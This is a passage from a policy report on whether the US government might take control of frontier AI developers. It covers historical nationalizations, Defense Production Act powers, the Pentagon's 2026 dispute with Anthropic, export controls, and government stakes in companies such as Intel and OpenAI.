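| Radio | 1912 law allows wartime use of stations (nearly 5 years before) | Navy asks Congress to buy all stations (about 3 months before) | April 1917 | March 1920, except stations the Navy had bought |
| Railways | 1916 law allows wartime seizure (16 months before) | Regulator proposes a takeover as one option (about 3 weeks before) | December 1917 | March 1920 |
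| Atomic bomb | Roosevelt forms the uranium committee (38 months before) | None, because of secrecy | December 1942 | Never, for weapons |

The length of the warning depends on where one starts counting. Historians can trace federal control of the railways back to 1916, or further back to the Hepburn Act, because they know how events ended. Someone reading the Army spending act in August 1916 could not know this. The United States was at peace, and Wilson was campaigning for re-election on having kept it out of war. The early steps required little of the government and left it free to go no further, whereas the late ones left companies very little time to respond.

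In each case, the government took control after a practical problem arose that the existing arrangement could not solve. The railway board could not make one company give up freight to another, radio operators could not stop interfering with each other, and university laboratories could not build factories. War made all three problems urgent. Among the arguments for a state AGI project, Aschenbrenner's point about theft comes closest to involving a problem of this kind, while the general claim that AI is important to national security does not involve one.

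### Technologies that stayed private

Barnett and Scher list how private firms usually develop national-security technology as an open research question. In semiconductors, the military supported private firms for a long time without taking them over. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, showed the transistor to military officers before announcing it in 1948, and they did not classify it. In 1962 the government bought practically every integrated circuit made in the United States, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. By the end of the decade, commercial customers were buying most of them.

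Alarm about foreign control did not lead to a takeover of the chip industry either. In 1987 the Japanese company Fujitsu dropped its plan to buy the chip maker Fairchild after senior American officials objected, much as the Navy had objected to the Marconi sale. That year the government also agreed to put about $100 million a year into Sematech, a research consortium of American chip companies whose members matched the money. The government has not nationalized the industry in the roughly forty years since, despite three apparent warning signs: a dominant military customer, a blocked foreign purchase and a large subsidy.

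The internet moved in the opposite direction, from the state to companies. The Pentagon's research agency paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, which began operating in 1969. In 1975 a military communications agency took over the network, which superficially resembled the Army's arrival in the uranium programme. But the military moved its own traffic to a separate network in 1983, and by 1995 commercial providers had replaced the government-funded backbone that carried academic traffic. The government could give up control because it wanted a reliable network for its own use and, unlike with the bomb, did not need to keep others from having one.

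These technologies may have escaped a takeover only because they grew up mostly in peacetime. But the railways are partial evidence that a world war does not always lead to lasting government control, even in an industry the government had taken over before. They carried far more freight in the Second World War than in the First, yet this time the companies coordinated well enough to keep control. The government seized the railways only briefly, on December 27, 1943, to prevent a strike, and returned them three weeks later.

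Military money is a poor sign on this evidence, because it came before the Army's bomb project but also funded chips and networks that the state did not take over. Objections to foreign buyers are little better as a sign. Legal authority to seize an industry was necessary for the railway and radio takeovers, but presidents have held such powers for decades without using them. The evidence is better for an official finding that voluntary cooperation has failed, such as the one the railway regulator sent to Congress. But a finding that an industry is failing does not always lead to a takeover. In the 1980s, officials found that American chip makers were losing to Japanese competitors, and they responded with a subsidy. A subsidy might help a company make better chips, but the committee of rival railways lacked authority over its members' trains, and money would not have provided it.

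### What so few cases can support

Suppose a sign had appeared before all three takeovers and in neither of the two cases without one, semiconductors and the internet. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case with the sign and one without it to each group. The estimated frequency of the sign is then four in five before takeovers and one in four otherwise, which makes it 3.2 times as likely when a takeover is coming. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 10 percent should raise it to about 26 percent after seeing the sign, which is a useful change but far from proof. The only historical signs considered here with a record this clean are orders that put an official in command, and those orders are the takeover itself.

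The true figure is probably lower. The railway and radio takeovers were not independent, because the same president ordered both in the same war. All the cases are American and famous, so historians have already picked out the steps that seem important in hindsight. The military has also funded hundreds of technologies that nobody took over and few people now discuss. Choosing other cases would also change the lessons. The rescues of banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009 began with financial collapse, not defence, and President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 ended within weeks, when the Supreme Court ruled against him.

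### What is different about AI

Private investors had put almost nothing into atomic bombs before the government got involved, whereas AI companies have already spent far more than the Manhattan Project did. The project cost $2 billion, which is between $28 billion and $37 billion in 2025 money, depending on the calculation. The four large American companies in Luong's comparison made about ten times that much AI-related investment in 2025 alone. A government that wanted its own project would have to outspend these companies, work through them or take what they had built.

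Paying the owners would also be harder than it was in 1917. Wilson's formula based payment on average income over three years, which suited railways with steady earnings. A developer that had lost money in each of those years would receive nothing. Its investors, who might value the company at hundreds of billions of dollars for its future profits, would surely dispute the price.

The railways had millions of customers when Wilson took them over, so an existing market does not by itself protect an industry from a state takeover. But those customers had few other ways to move freight, and the government could keep ordinary traffic running alongside military trains. Many of an American AI developer's customers are abroad and could switch to a Chinese or European model if they did not trust one run by the US government. That gives the government a reason to leave the commercial business in private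 hands, as it did with international radio, and to seek control over the strategic uses instead.

The greatest difference between these takeovers and one of an AI developer may be the knowledge held by staff. Railway workers kept their jobs in 1917, and when RCA absorbed American Marconi, employees noticed only "a different company name on the pay check". Their skills were fairly common, unlike those of the specialists who train frontier models. These specialists could resign, and many are foreign citizens who might not get a security clearance. The uranium programme had this problem in 1940, when Bush's reorganised committee excluded foreign-born scientists from membership in deference to the Army and Navy, even though they had been the programme's scientific core.

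The Navy faced the same shortage in radio, on a smaller scale, and began recruiting early. In December 1915, sixteen months before it took over the stations, it asked companies to have their operators enrol for wartime service, and about 200 had applied by its 1916 report, as Howeth notes. The US Army took a much smaller step in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, as part-time reserve officers. That is too few people to run an AI laboratory. A reserve unit of several hundred engineers who train frontier models would be closer to what the Navy did, and harder to explain as a way of getting advice.

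## What legal powers could force an AI developer to work for the state?

The railway and radio takeovers both rested on laws that Congress had passed in peacetime. The law mentioned most often for AI is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from September 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business, pay for new production and demand information. It no longer lets the president take a company's property. Congress let four of the Act's seven original parts expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

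### Priority orders and allocation

Under Title I of the Act, the president can make a company accept a government contract and perform it before its other work. Commerce Department rules set two grades of order. A DO-rated order goes ahead of commercial orders, and a DX-rated order goes ahead of both. The U.S.-China Commission wanted DX ratings for AI equipment. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 DO-rated orders a year, mostly for ordinary goods. Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

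A developer that received such an order might have to serve military analysts before commercial customers whenever its computers were busy. An order to a chip maker could matter more. If the government wanted 100,000 processors for its own cluster, a DX rating could put its order ahead of orders that OpenAI and Google had placed months earlier. Neither company could sue the chip maker for the delay, because the Act protects suppliers who break other contracts to comply. This protection can also cover informal requests. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over airliners delivered late during the Vietnam War, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Act could excuse delays caused by military work that officials had only informally urged. A developer could therefore move its computing to government work after a phone call, without a formal order that outsiders could see.

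Allocation is a stronger power because it lets the government divide a whole supply, including the part that goes to private buyers. It takes three forms. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for orders the government has not yet placed, a directive orders the company to take or stop an action, and an allotment caps how much may go to a particular use. For example, a cloud company might have to hold back a fifth of its AI processors, or officials might limit the number of chips in any private training run. A government that directed most of the country's advanced chips to one project would decide who could train a frontier model, without owning a developer. Officials have seldom used allocation since the Cold War, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

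The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The statute applies this test only to general distribution, so a single priority order does not have to meet it, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a condition on all of Title I. Advanced chips would pass the test more easily than access to a chatbot, which several companies sell.

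A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would narrow these powers. Under the bill, the president could use Title I only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The emergency requirement is a weak limit because presidents declare emergencies freely and dozens are usually in force. The time limit would matter more to an AGI project that needed the country's chips for several years. By August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

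### Money, information and agreements

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Republicans put $1 billion into this in 2025. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), some of it has gone to a gas pipeline to New York ($42 million), power lines in Virginia and West Virginia (up to $50 million) and 13 coal-fired power plants (up to $425 million). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". These projects support that complaint, and a definition that covers coal plants could also cover data centres.

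The government could use Title III to help a developer build a data centre, or promise to buy computing from it. President Trump has already declared transformers and transmission lines essential to national defense, and AI data centres need both. But a developer can decline a loan, and $1 billion is small next to the hundreds of billions that the large companies spend. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA work in fiscal 2027, but the main items that the Congressional Research Service lists from that request are chemicals, minerals and missiles.

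Title VII lets officials require reports, records and testimony, and inspect a company's premises. They could make a developer disclose its test results, the size of its clusters or the security around its model weights. The government often uses this power for industry surveys. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers in November 2026 to find out what was holding back 3D printing in defence production. That survey is not a sign that the government is moving to nationalize 3D printing.

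Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors work together under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law. The railway board of 1917 lacked that protection. Frontier developers could use such an agreement to share security information or pool their computing, and the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner predicts would probably need one. The president must first find a possible threat to national defense. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a memorandum of June 11, 2026 that makes this finding for the munitions industry in the Act's own words. A similar finding about AI would deserve attention, although the companies would still have to agree.

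Under the same title, the government can recruit a reserve of industry executives to enter public service in an emergency. It could use this power to create a reserve of AI engineers, similar to the Navy's enrolment of radio operators, but the engineers would have to volunteer.

Most of the Act is in force until December 11, 2026. It was due to expire on September 30, but a stopgap spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) extended it. The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The new expiry date is weak evidence of anyone's plans for AI, because Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times.

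Some powers would survive a lapse of the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and on protecting suppliers from lawsuits. When the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used older statutes to keep giving military orders priority.

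### The reporting duty of 2023

The government has used the Defense Production Act on AI developers once, and only to get information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers of such models had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The Commerce Department began demanding the information in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make the reports quarterly.

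Critics argued that this stretched the law, because Congress had let officials collect information in order to carry out the Act, and Biden wanted to monitor an industry whose products might be dangerous, not to ration or subsidise AI. Supporters replied that a government can't judge what the defence industry can supply, or how reliably, without asking. No court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the quarterly rule never took effect. The revocation left the underlying power intact, so a later president could try again.

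### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened a much more intrusive use of the Act. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract included the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would have removed those limits.

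Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon might label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of military systems, or invoke the DPA to make it supply Claude without the safeguards. Amodei refused on February 26 and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The government could answer that a supplier may be both indispensable and unreliable, and that compulsory orders exist for that situation. That argument only works if the Pentagon needs the supplier, and the Pentagon soon decided that it could manage without Anthropic.

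The Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the later court opinion. On March 3, Hegseth signed a determination that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By then, OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified work.

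The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found one designation illegal. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.

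Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth didn't give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

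Neither case decides whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to comply, because the Pentagon never issued an order under it. The cases concern a buyer's power to refuse a product. A government that removes a developer's models from its own systems is, if anything, moving away from running that developer, although seeing this happen may make other developers more obedient.

### Could the Act force a company to change its model?

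The Pentagon could have used the Act to order Anthropic either to supply the existing Claude without the contractual limits or to train a version that no longer refused certain tasks. Even without those limits, the existing model might still refuse tasks it had been trained to refuse.

The government's argument begins with the breadth of Title I of the Defense Production Act. The president can require any company "capable" of performing an order to accept it, and can allocate services on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. The government also has a precedent for making a company supply something new. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors make ventilators, which it had never sold, and the government soon signed a $489 million contract with the company for 30,000 of them. The government can also argue that Anthropic had already loosened its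 terms for national security customers, so it could hardly claim that it sold one fixed product to everyone.

Anthropic would have had good arguments against such an order. Title I of the Defense Production Act mainly governs whose orders are filled first, and a company that sells Claude only with limits has no unlimited version to deliver. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject an order if it does not supply the product or the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale, though the department can override this. The General Motors order is a weak precedent because the company was already preparing to make ventilators and did not challenge it. The Supreme Court has also become wary of presidents claiming large new powers under old economic laws. In February 2026, days before Hegseth's ultimatum, it ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not authorize tariffs.

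A company could also object on free-speech grounds to retraining a model, arguing that its choices about what the model will say are a form of expression. That argument is less certain to succeed, particularly for a model that picks out targets on a classified network and publishes nothing.

The government would probably win in court if it ordered ordinary access to a model on the developer's usual terms. The outcome would be less certain if it ordered the developer to drop those terms, and an order to retrain the model looks hardest to defend. A retraining order would also be hard to enforce, because a judge can more easily tell whether a company has delivered 500 engines than whether its researchers did their best to build a model they objected to.

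### The steel mills and the price of a takeover

Taking over a developer outright would raise the question of whether a president can seize private companies without authorization from Congress, which the Supreme Court considered in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Court ruled six to three against the seizure, because no statute authorized it and the Constitution did not give the president the power to order it alone. The Defense Production Act (DPA) still included a requisition power then, but the government had not followed the required procedure, which its lawyers called too slow for the crisis.

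Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the usual way to analyse such disputes. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. A priority order for access to a model would fall in the strongest category, because Title I authorizes such orders. Seizing a laboratory under the DPA would probably fall in the weakest, because Congress let the requisition power lapse. But courts have sometimes interpreted congressional silence in the president's favour. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the president suspend private claims against Iran in American courts and send them to an international tribunal, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

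Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take possession of a company's plant, with fair compensation, if the company refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote this for factories that make "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether an AI model counts. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the government to take over communications facilities in war or under threat of war. A data centre might qualify, though that would stretch the law a good deal. A new statute would give a president a much stronger legal basis for seizing a developer, so a bill granting this power would be an important sign.

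Truman held the steel mills for eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown*, and the owners got them back in working order. A court could not restore an AI developer so completely, because officials who held its servers for eight weeks could copy the model weights. If the court ordered them to delete the copies, it would be hard to verify that they had done so. *Youngstown* therefore protects a developer's buildings and future research better than its existing models.

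The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, but courts generally will not stop a taking if a law authorizes it and the owner can sue for payment afterwards. The payment can exceed the value of the equipment. After the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owner might also be owed for lost customers. The Court has also treated trade secrets as property, which would help a developer claim payment for its weights.

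A government that seized a frontier developer would therefore owe roughly its market value as a going business, perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. It could owe much less if it took only computing time or priority on deliveries, because it would pay for those under the contract. Customers whose orders were delayed as a result would probably get nothing from the government. In 1923 the Supreme Court rejected a claim from a company that had contracted to buy steel before the government requisitioned the mill's output. Under the constitution, commanding a developer's output would thus cost the government much less than taking ownership of the developer, which supports the soft nationalization forecast.

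### Export controls as leverage

Export controls do not depend on the DPA and have no expiry date. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. The law exempts such decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

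The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models showed how far this power can reach. According to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, it covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans could still use the models in theory. The restriction may be open to legal challenge, because the Commerce Department had long held that renting out computing over the internet was not in itself an export. But a company whose product is offline may not be able to wait for a court to rule.

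In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents them as one of several tools he was ready to use, and he also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department. By his account, reported by Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Anthropic refused in June to pull back a model after officials learned that its safeguards had been bypassed, and the controls were in place within two hours. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported at the time that another official had blamed the company's "recklessness". Both accounts come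 from government officials, and Anthropic had called the problem limited.

An export control can only forbid things, so officials cannot use one to order a developer to train a military model or drop a research project. They can still achieve this by threatening to impose one, because a company that would lose its foreign customers and many of its researchers might agree to almost anything reasonable. Michael's remarks about export controls are therefore a better sign of soft nationalization than they might seem, especially if officials demand a say in what the developer trains in exchange for not imposing a control. So far officials have asked for safer releases and for cooperation, which a government might also want from an industry it intended to leave in private hands.

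If the government used this threat often, foreign customers would switch to suppliers that Washington could not cut off, which would weaken both the American industry and the threat itself. The California ruling suggests that a developer could also resist the threat by arguing that officials were using export law to punish it for its views.

### Staff can leave

None of these powers lets the government force the people who know how to build the next model to keep working. Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so the government could compel Anthropic to accept an order but not its researchers to stay and carry it out. California, where several frontier developers are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

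AI researchers have shown that they can organise quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened within days to move to Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him. Those employees had a willing employer and shares to protect, so the case doesn't prove that they would resist a government order. Many would stay for patriotism, money or interest in the work. But losing even a few people could do a government project a lot of harm, because a small number of staff hold much of the unwritten knowledge about a large training run. Export controls could add to the loss by shutting a developer's foreign researchers out of the model they work on.

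A government that only wants to use an existing model has less need of the developer's staff. With the weights and enough computing power, a modest team could keep the model running for years, though rivals would soon overtake it. As models do more of the research, the weights may become more valuable, and threatening to resign may give staff less leverage. For now, a government that wanted frontier research would have strong reasons to negotiate.

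### How much each use would reveal

The table ranks these uses from the weakest sign of state control to the strongest.

| Use of legal power | An explanation that leaves developers independent | Weight as a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, or demand for test results | Officials want to know what the models can do | Very low |
| DO-rated order for access to a model | The Pentagon rates most of what it buys | Low |
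| DX-rated order for AI chips | The military needs a cluster for its own work | Moderate |
| Allocation of computing across the industry | A war or blockade has cut off the supply of chips | High if one project gets most of it |
| Order to hand over a model's weights | Officials want to test or protect a dangerous model | High |
| Order to train a model to the state's design | Hard to find one | Very high |

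A government's allocation of computing power is hard to interpret without knowing who receives it. If a conflict over Taiwan stopped chip deliveries, even a government with no interest in AGI might ration the remaining chips, probably favouring hospitals, banks and weapons makers along with AI developers. Rationing that sent most of the chips to a single training cluster would already be close to a government-run project.

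An order to train a model is a stronger sign of a government-run AGI project than an order to hand over weights, because it puts officials in charge of the research, which such a project requires. An order to hand over weights gives them one finished model, though it would alarm the developer's owners more because it takes their most valuable asset.

Threats deserve less weight than orders. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened one of the strongest measures, forcing a developer to remove a model's safeguards, but a week later it was arranging to do without the model. The threat still indicated what officials thought the Act allowed, and they may be more willing to use the Act against a developer they cannot replace.

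## Would a government shareholding give the state control?

Shares usually combine a claim on a company's profits with votes on its decisions, but a company can issue one without the other. Some shares carry no votes, some carry ten votes each, and some carry no claim on profits but let the holder veto a merger. A government that owns 5 percent of an AI developer could have almost no influence over it or a great deal, depending on the terms of its shares.

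| Holding | What the state could do with it |
|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Collect dividends and sell at a profit |
| Voting shares, less than half | Vote on directors and mergers, and lose if most other owners disagree |
| Warrants | Buy shares later at a fixed price, with no votes until then |
| Board seat | See internal plans and cast one vote among several |
| Golden share | Veto whatever decisions the share's terms list |
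| Majority of votes | Elect the board, which hires and fires the chief executive |
| Conservatorship | Run the company in place of its shareholders, directors and managers |

A board seat gives the state limited control, because a director normally owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders and can't simply follow officials' instructions. Only a majority or a conservatorship lets the state tell managers what to do. But officials who hold a veto can offer not to use it in return for something they want.

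### Intel, MP Materials and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using money it had already promised to Intel, mostly as grants for factories. Fortune (2025) reports President Trump's larger figure of $11.1 billion, which includes $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. The shares carry votes, but the government promised to vote with Intel's board on almost every question, and it took no board seat. The government also received warrants to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but it can use them only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business, so they in effect penalize Intel for selling the factories.

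Trump pressured Intel before the government owned any of it. On August 7, 2025, he demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in China. Tan kept his job and two weeks later agreed to the deal that gave the government its stake. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and Trump regretted not having asked for more. Malay Mail (2026) reported that he also thought the government could sell the shares gradually, which suggests that he saw the stake as an investment rather than a way to run Intel.

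A month before the Intel deal, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. It can convert the stock into ordinary shares, and it also received warrants. Together they could give it about 15 percent of the company and make it the largest shareholder. But the Pentagon's influence comes mostly from the contracts it signed at the same time, which make MP so dependent on it as a customer that MP would listen to it even without the shares. The Pentagon guaranteed MP at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time, and promised that a planned magnet factory would have buyers for everything it made.

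The US government paid nothing for its golden share in US Steel, which it demanded in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for $14.9 billion. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president appoint one director and block US Steel from moving its headquarters or jobs abroad, cutting its promised investment or closing certain plants. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after the commerce secretary reportedly warned that Trump would use the veto. British governments used golden shares in the 1980s to keep vetoes over companies they were privatising, and Chinese authorities hold similar shares in some internet companies.

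The deal that cost the government nothing therefore gave it the most formal control of the three. A similar share in an AI developer could require the company to get official consent before releasing a model or selling a data centre. Officials still could not order a training run, but a developer that needed their consent for every release would have good reason to ask what they wanted it to build.

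### Stakes in AI developers, June to December 2026

No frontier developer had announced a transfer of shares to the US government by early December 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman had been promoting the idea to the administration for about a year by June, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and people in the industry were talking about stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders then proposed 50 percent. A few days later, on June 5, Trump spoke about taking stakes.

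Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would tax companies in new shares, on June 18. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them to the government, halving the existing owners' stake. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI or advanced robotics revenue, so it would reach well beyond the frontier developers. It would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and companies with other businesses, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would have to separate them from AI by the same deadline.

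The bill summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a seven-member commission that would vote the government's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, with no more than four from any one party. The commission would also put representatives on each company's board. These representatives would have to pursue the commission's goals, including worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of the company's finances, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. This would remove the legal duty that normally keeps a director from acting as an official's agent.

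With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any shareholder decision but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one. In a listed company, where many small investors never vote, half would usually be enough to win. The bill would therefore come very close to nationalization, although *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes it largely as a way to share wealth. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, or about $350 billion, enough for more than $1,000 per American. The industry pays few dividends, so the fund would probably have to raise the money by selling shares, which would reduce its votes.

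CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* noted in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The November elections changed who will control Congress from January 2027. But the bill lapses with the old Congress, and a new version would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

On July 2 the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a plan in private talks for each leading AI company to give a 5 percent stake to American sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Other outlets described an offer of 5 percent of OpenAI alone. Within days PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. Anthropic had publicly supported the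 idea of a national wealth fund with stakes in AI, so any objection it had may have been to this particular plan.

In an interview that TIME published on October 1, Trump said he would not nationalize the frontier laboratories. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also reports his claim that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. He seems to be interested mainly in the profit, which makes a deal more likely than if he cared only about control, but also makes it a weaker sign of a takeover.

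### What 5 percent of OpenAI would buy

In November OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or roughly $180 per American if the government sold the shares and handed out the money. The valuation is uncertain. In September OpenAI had hoped for at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered its target when investors showed less interest than expected, and the round was still open on December 1 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

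If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, every other owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth. The stake of the nonprofit that controls the company would fall from its current 26 percent to 24.7 percent. If each share carried one vote on ordinary matters, the government would have 5 percent of the votes on a merger, for example, and could block it only if owners of about another 45 percent also objected.

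A government shareholder in OpenAI would have no vote on who joins the board. When the company restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general insisted that the nonprofit keep the sole power to appoint directors, according to Delaware News (2025). The advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit's right to remove directors is not exclusive, so other shareholders may have a part in removing one, but the nonprofit would choose the replacement. The nonprofit can also halt the release of a model. Delaware obtained more influence over OpenAI's structure than a 5 percent shareholder would have, even though it owned no shares.

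The stake would give the government a few minor powers. It could ask to inspect some company records, and it could sue over OpenAI's duties as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its owners' profits. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2 percent go to court to enforce that duty. A judge might examine whether the directors had properly considered OpenAI's mission, but would be unlikely to decide which model the company develops next. If the government accepted terms like those at Intel, it would have to vote with the board.

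The same percentage of Anthropic would carry even fewer votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, a company of its founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes and no claim on profits. A trust holds another class of shares that elects most of the board. Five percent of the ordinary shares would carry roughly 2.5 percent of the votes, or a little more because some of Anthropic's other shares have none. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, so the government could now buy ordinary shares there if Congress gave it the money, but even all of them would not give it a majority of the votes.

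### Taking only the shares that carry control

This concentration of power may make a takeover cheaper. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government could seize only the founders' share and the trust's shares, which together control Anthropic. The government would have to pay for these shares, but the price might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking for its listing, because they carry no claim on the company's profits. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, and Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that the trust might act against their financial interests.

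Porcaro calls the idea novel and expects lawsuits. A court might well refuse to treat control of a trillion-dollar company as nearly worthless, since investors would pay a lot for it if its holders could sell it. The president would also need authority from Congress, as President Truman did to seize the steel mills. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' extra-vote shares generally turn into ordinary ones when they change hands, and the same rule might apply to a seizure. A government could try to override that rule by statute, but the statute would then be a nationalization law.

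Even so, by this argument a high market value protects a developer from nationalization less than it appears to, because the usual cost estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars assumes that the government would pay for the whole business. An official proposal to take only the control shares would be a much stronger sign of nationalization than a proposal to buy 5 percent of the ordinary shares, because the control shares earn nothing and are useful only for running the company.

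### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

Financial failure is a separate, quicker route to ownership, and it largely removed the problem of compensation when the US government took a stake in the insurer AIG. In September 2008 AIG could not meet its payments on contracts that protected banks and investors against losses on mortgage securities. The Federal Reserve lent it up to $85 billion and demanded a 79.9 percent stake in return, and the Treasury secretary chose a new chief executive. AIG's largest shareholder, a company run by a former AIG chief executive, later sued. In 2015 a judge agreed that the Fed had lacked the authority to demand the shares but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court ended the case in 2017, ruling that the shareholder had no standing to sue.

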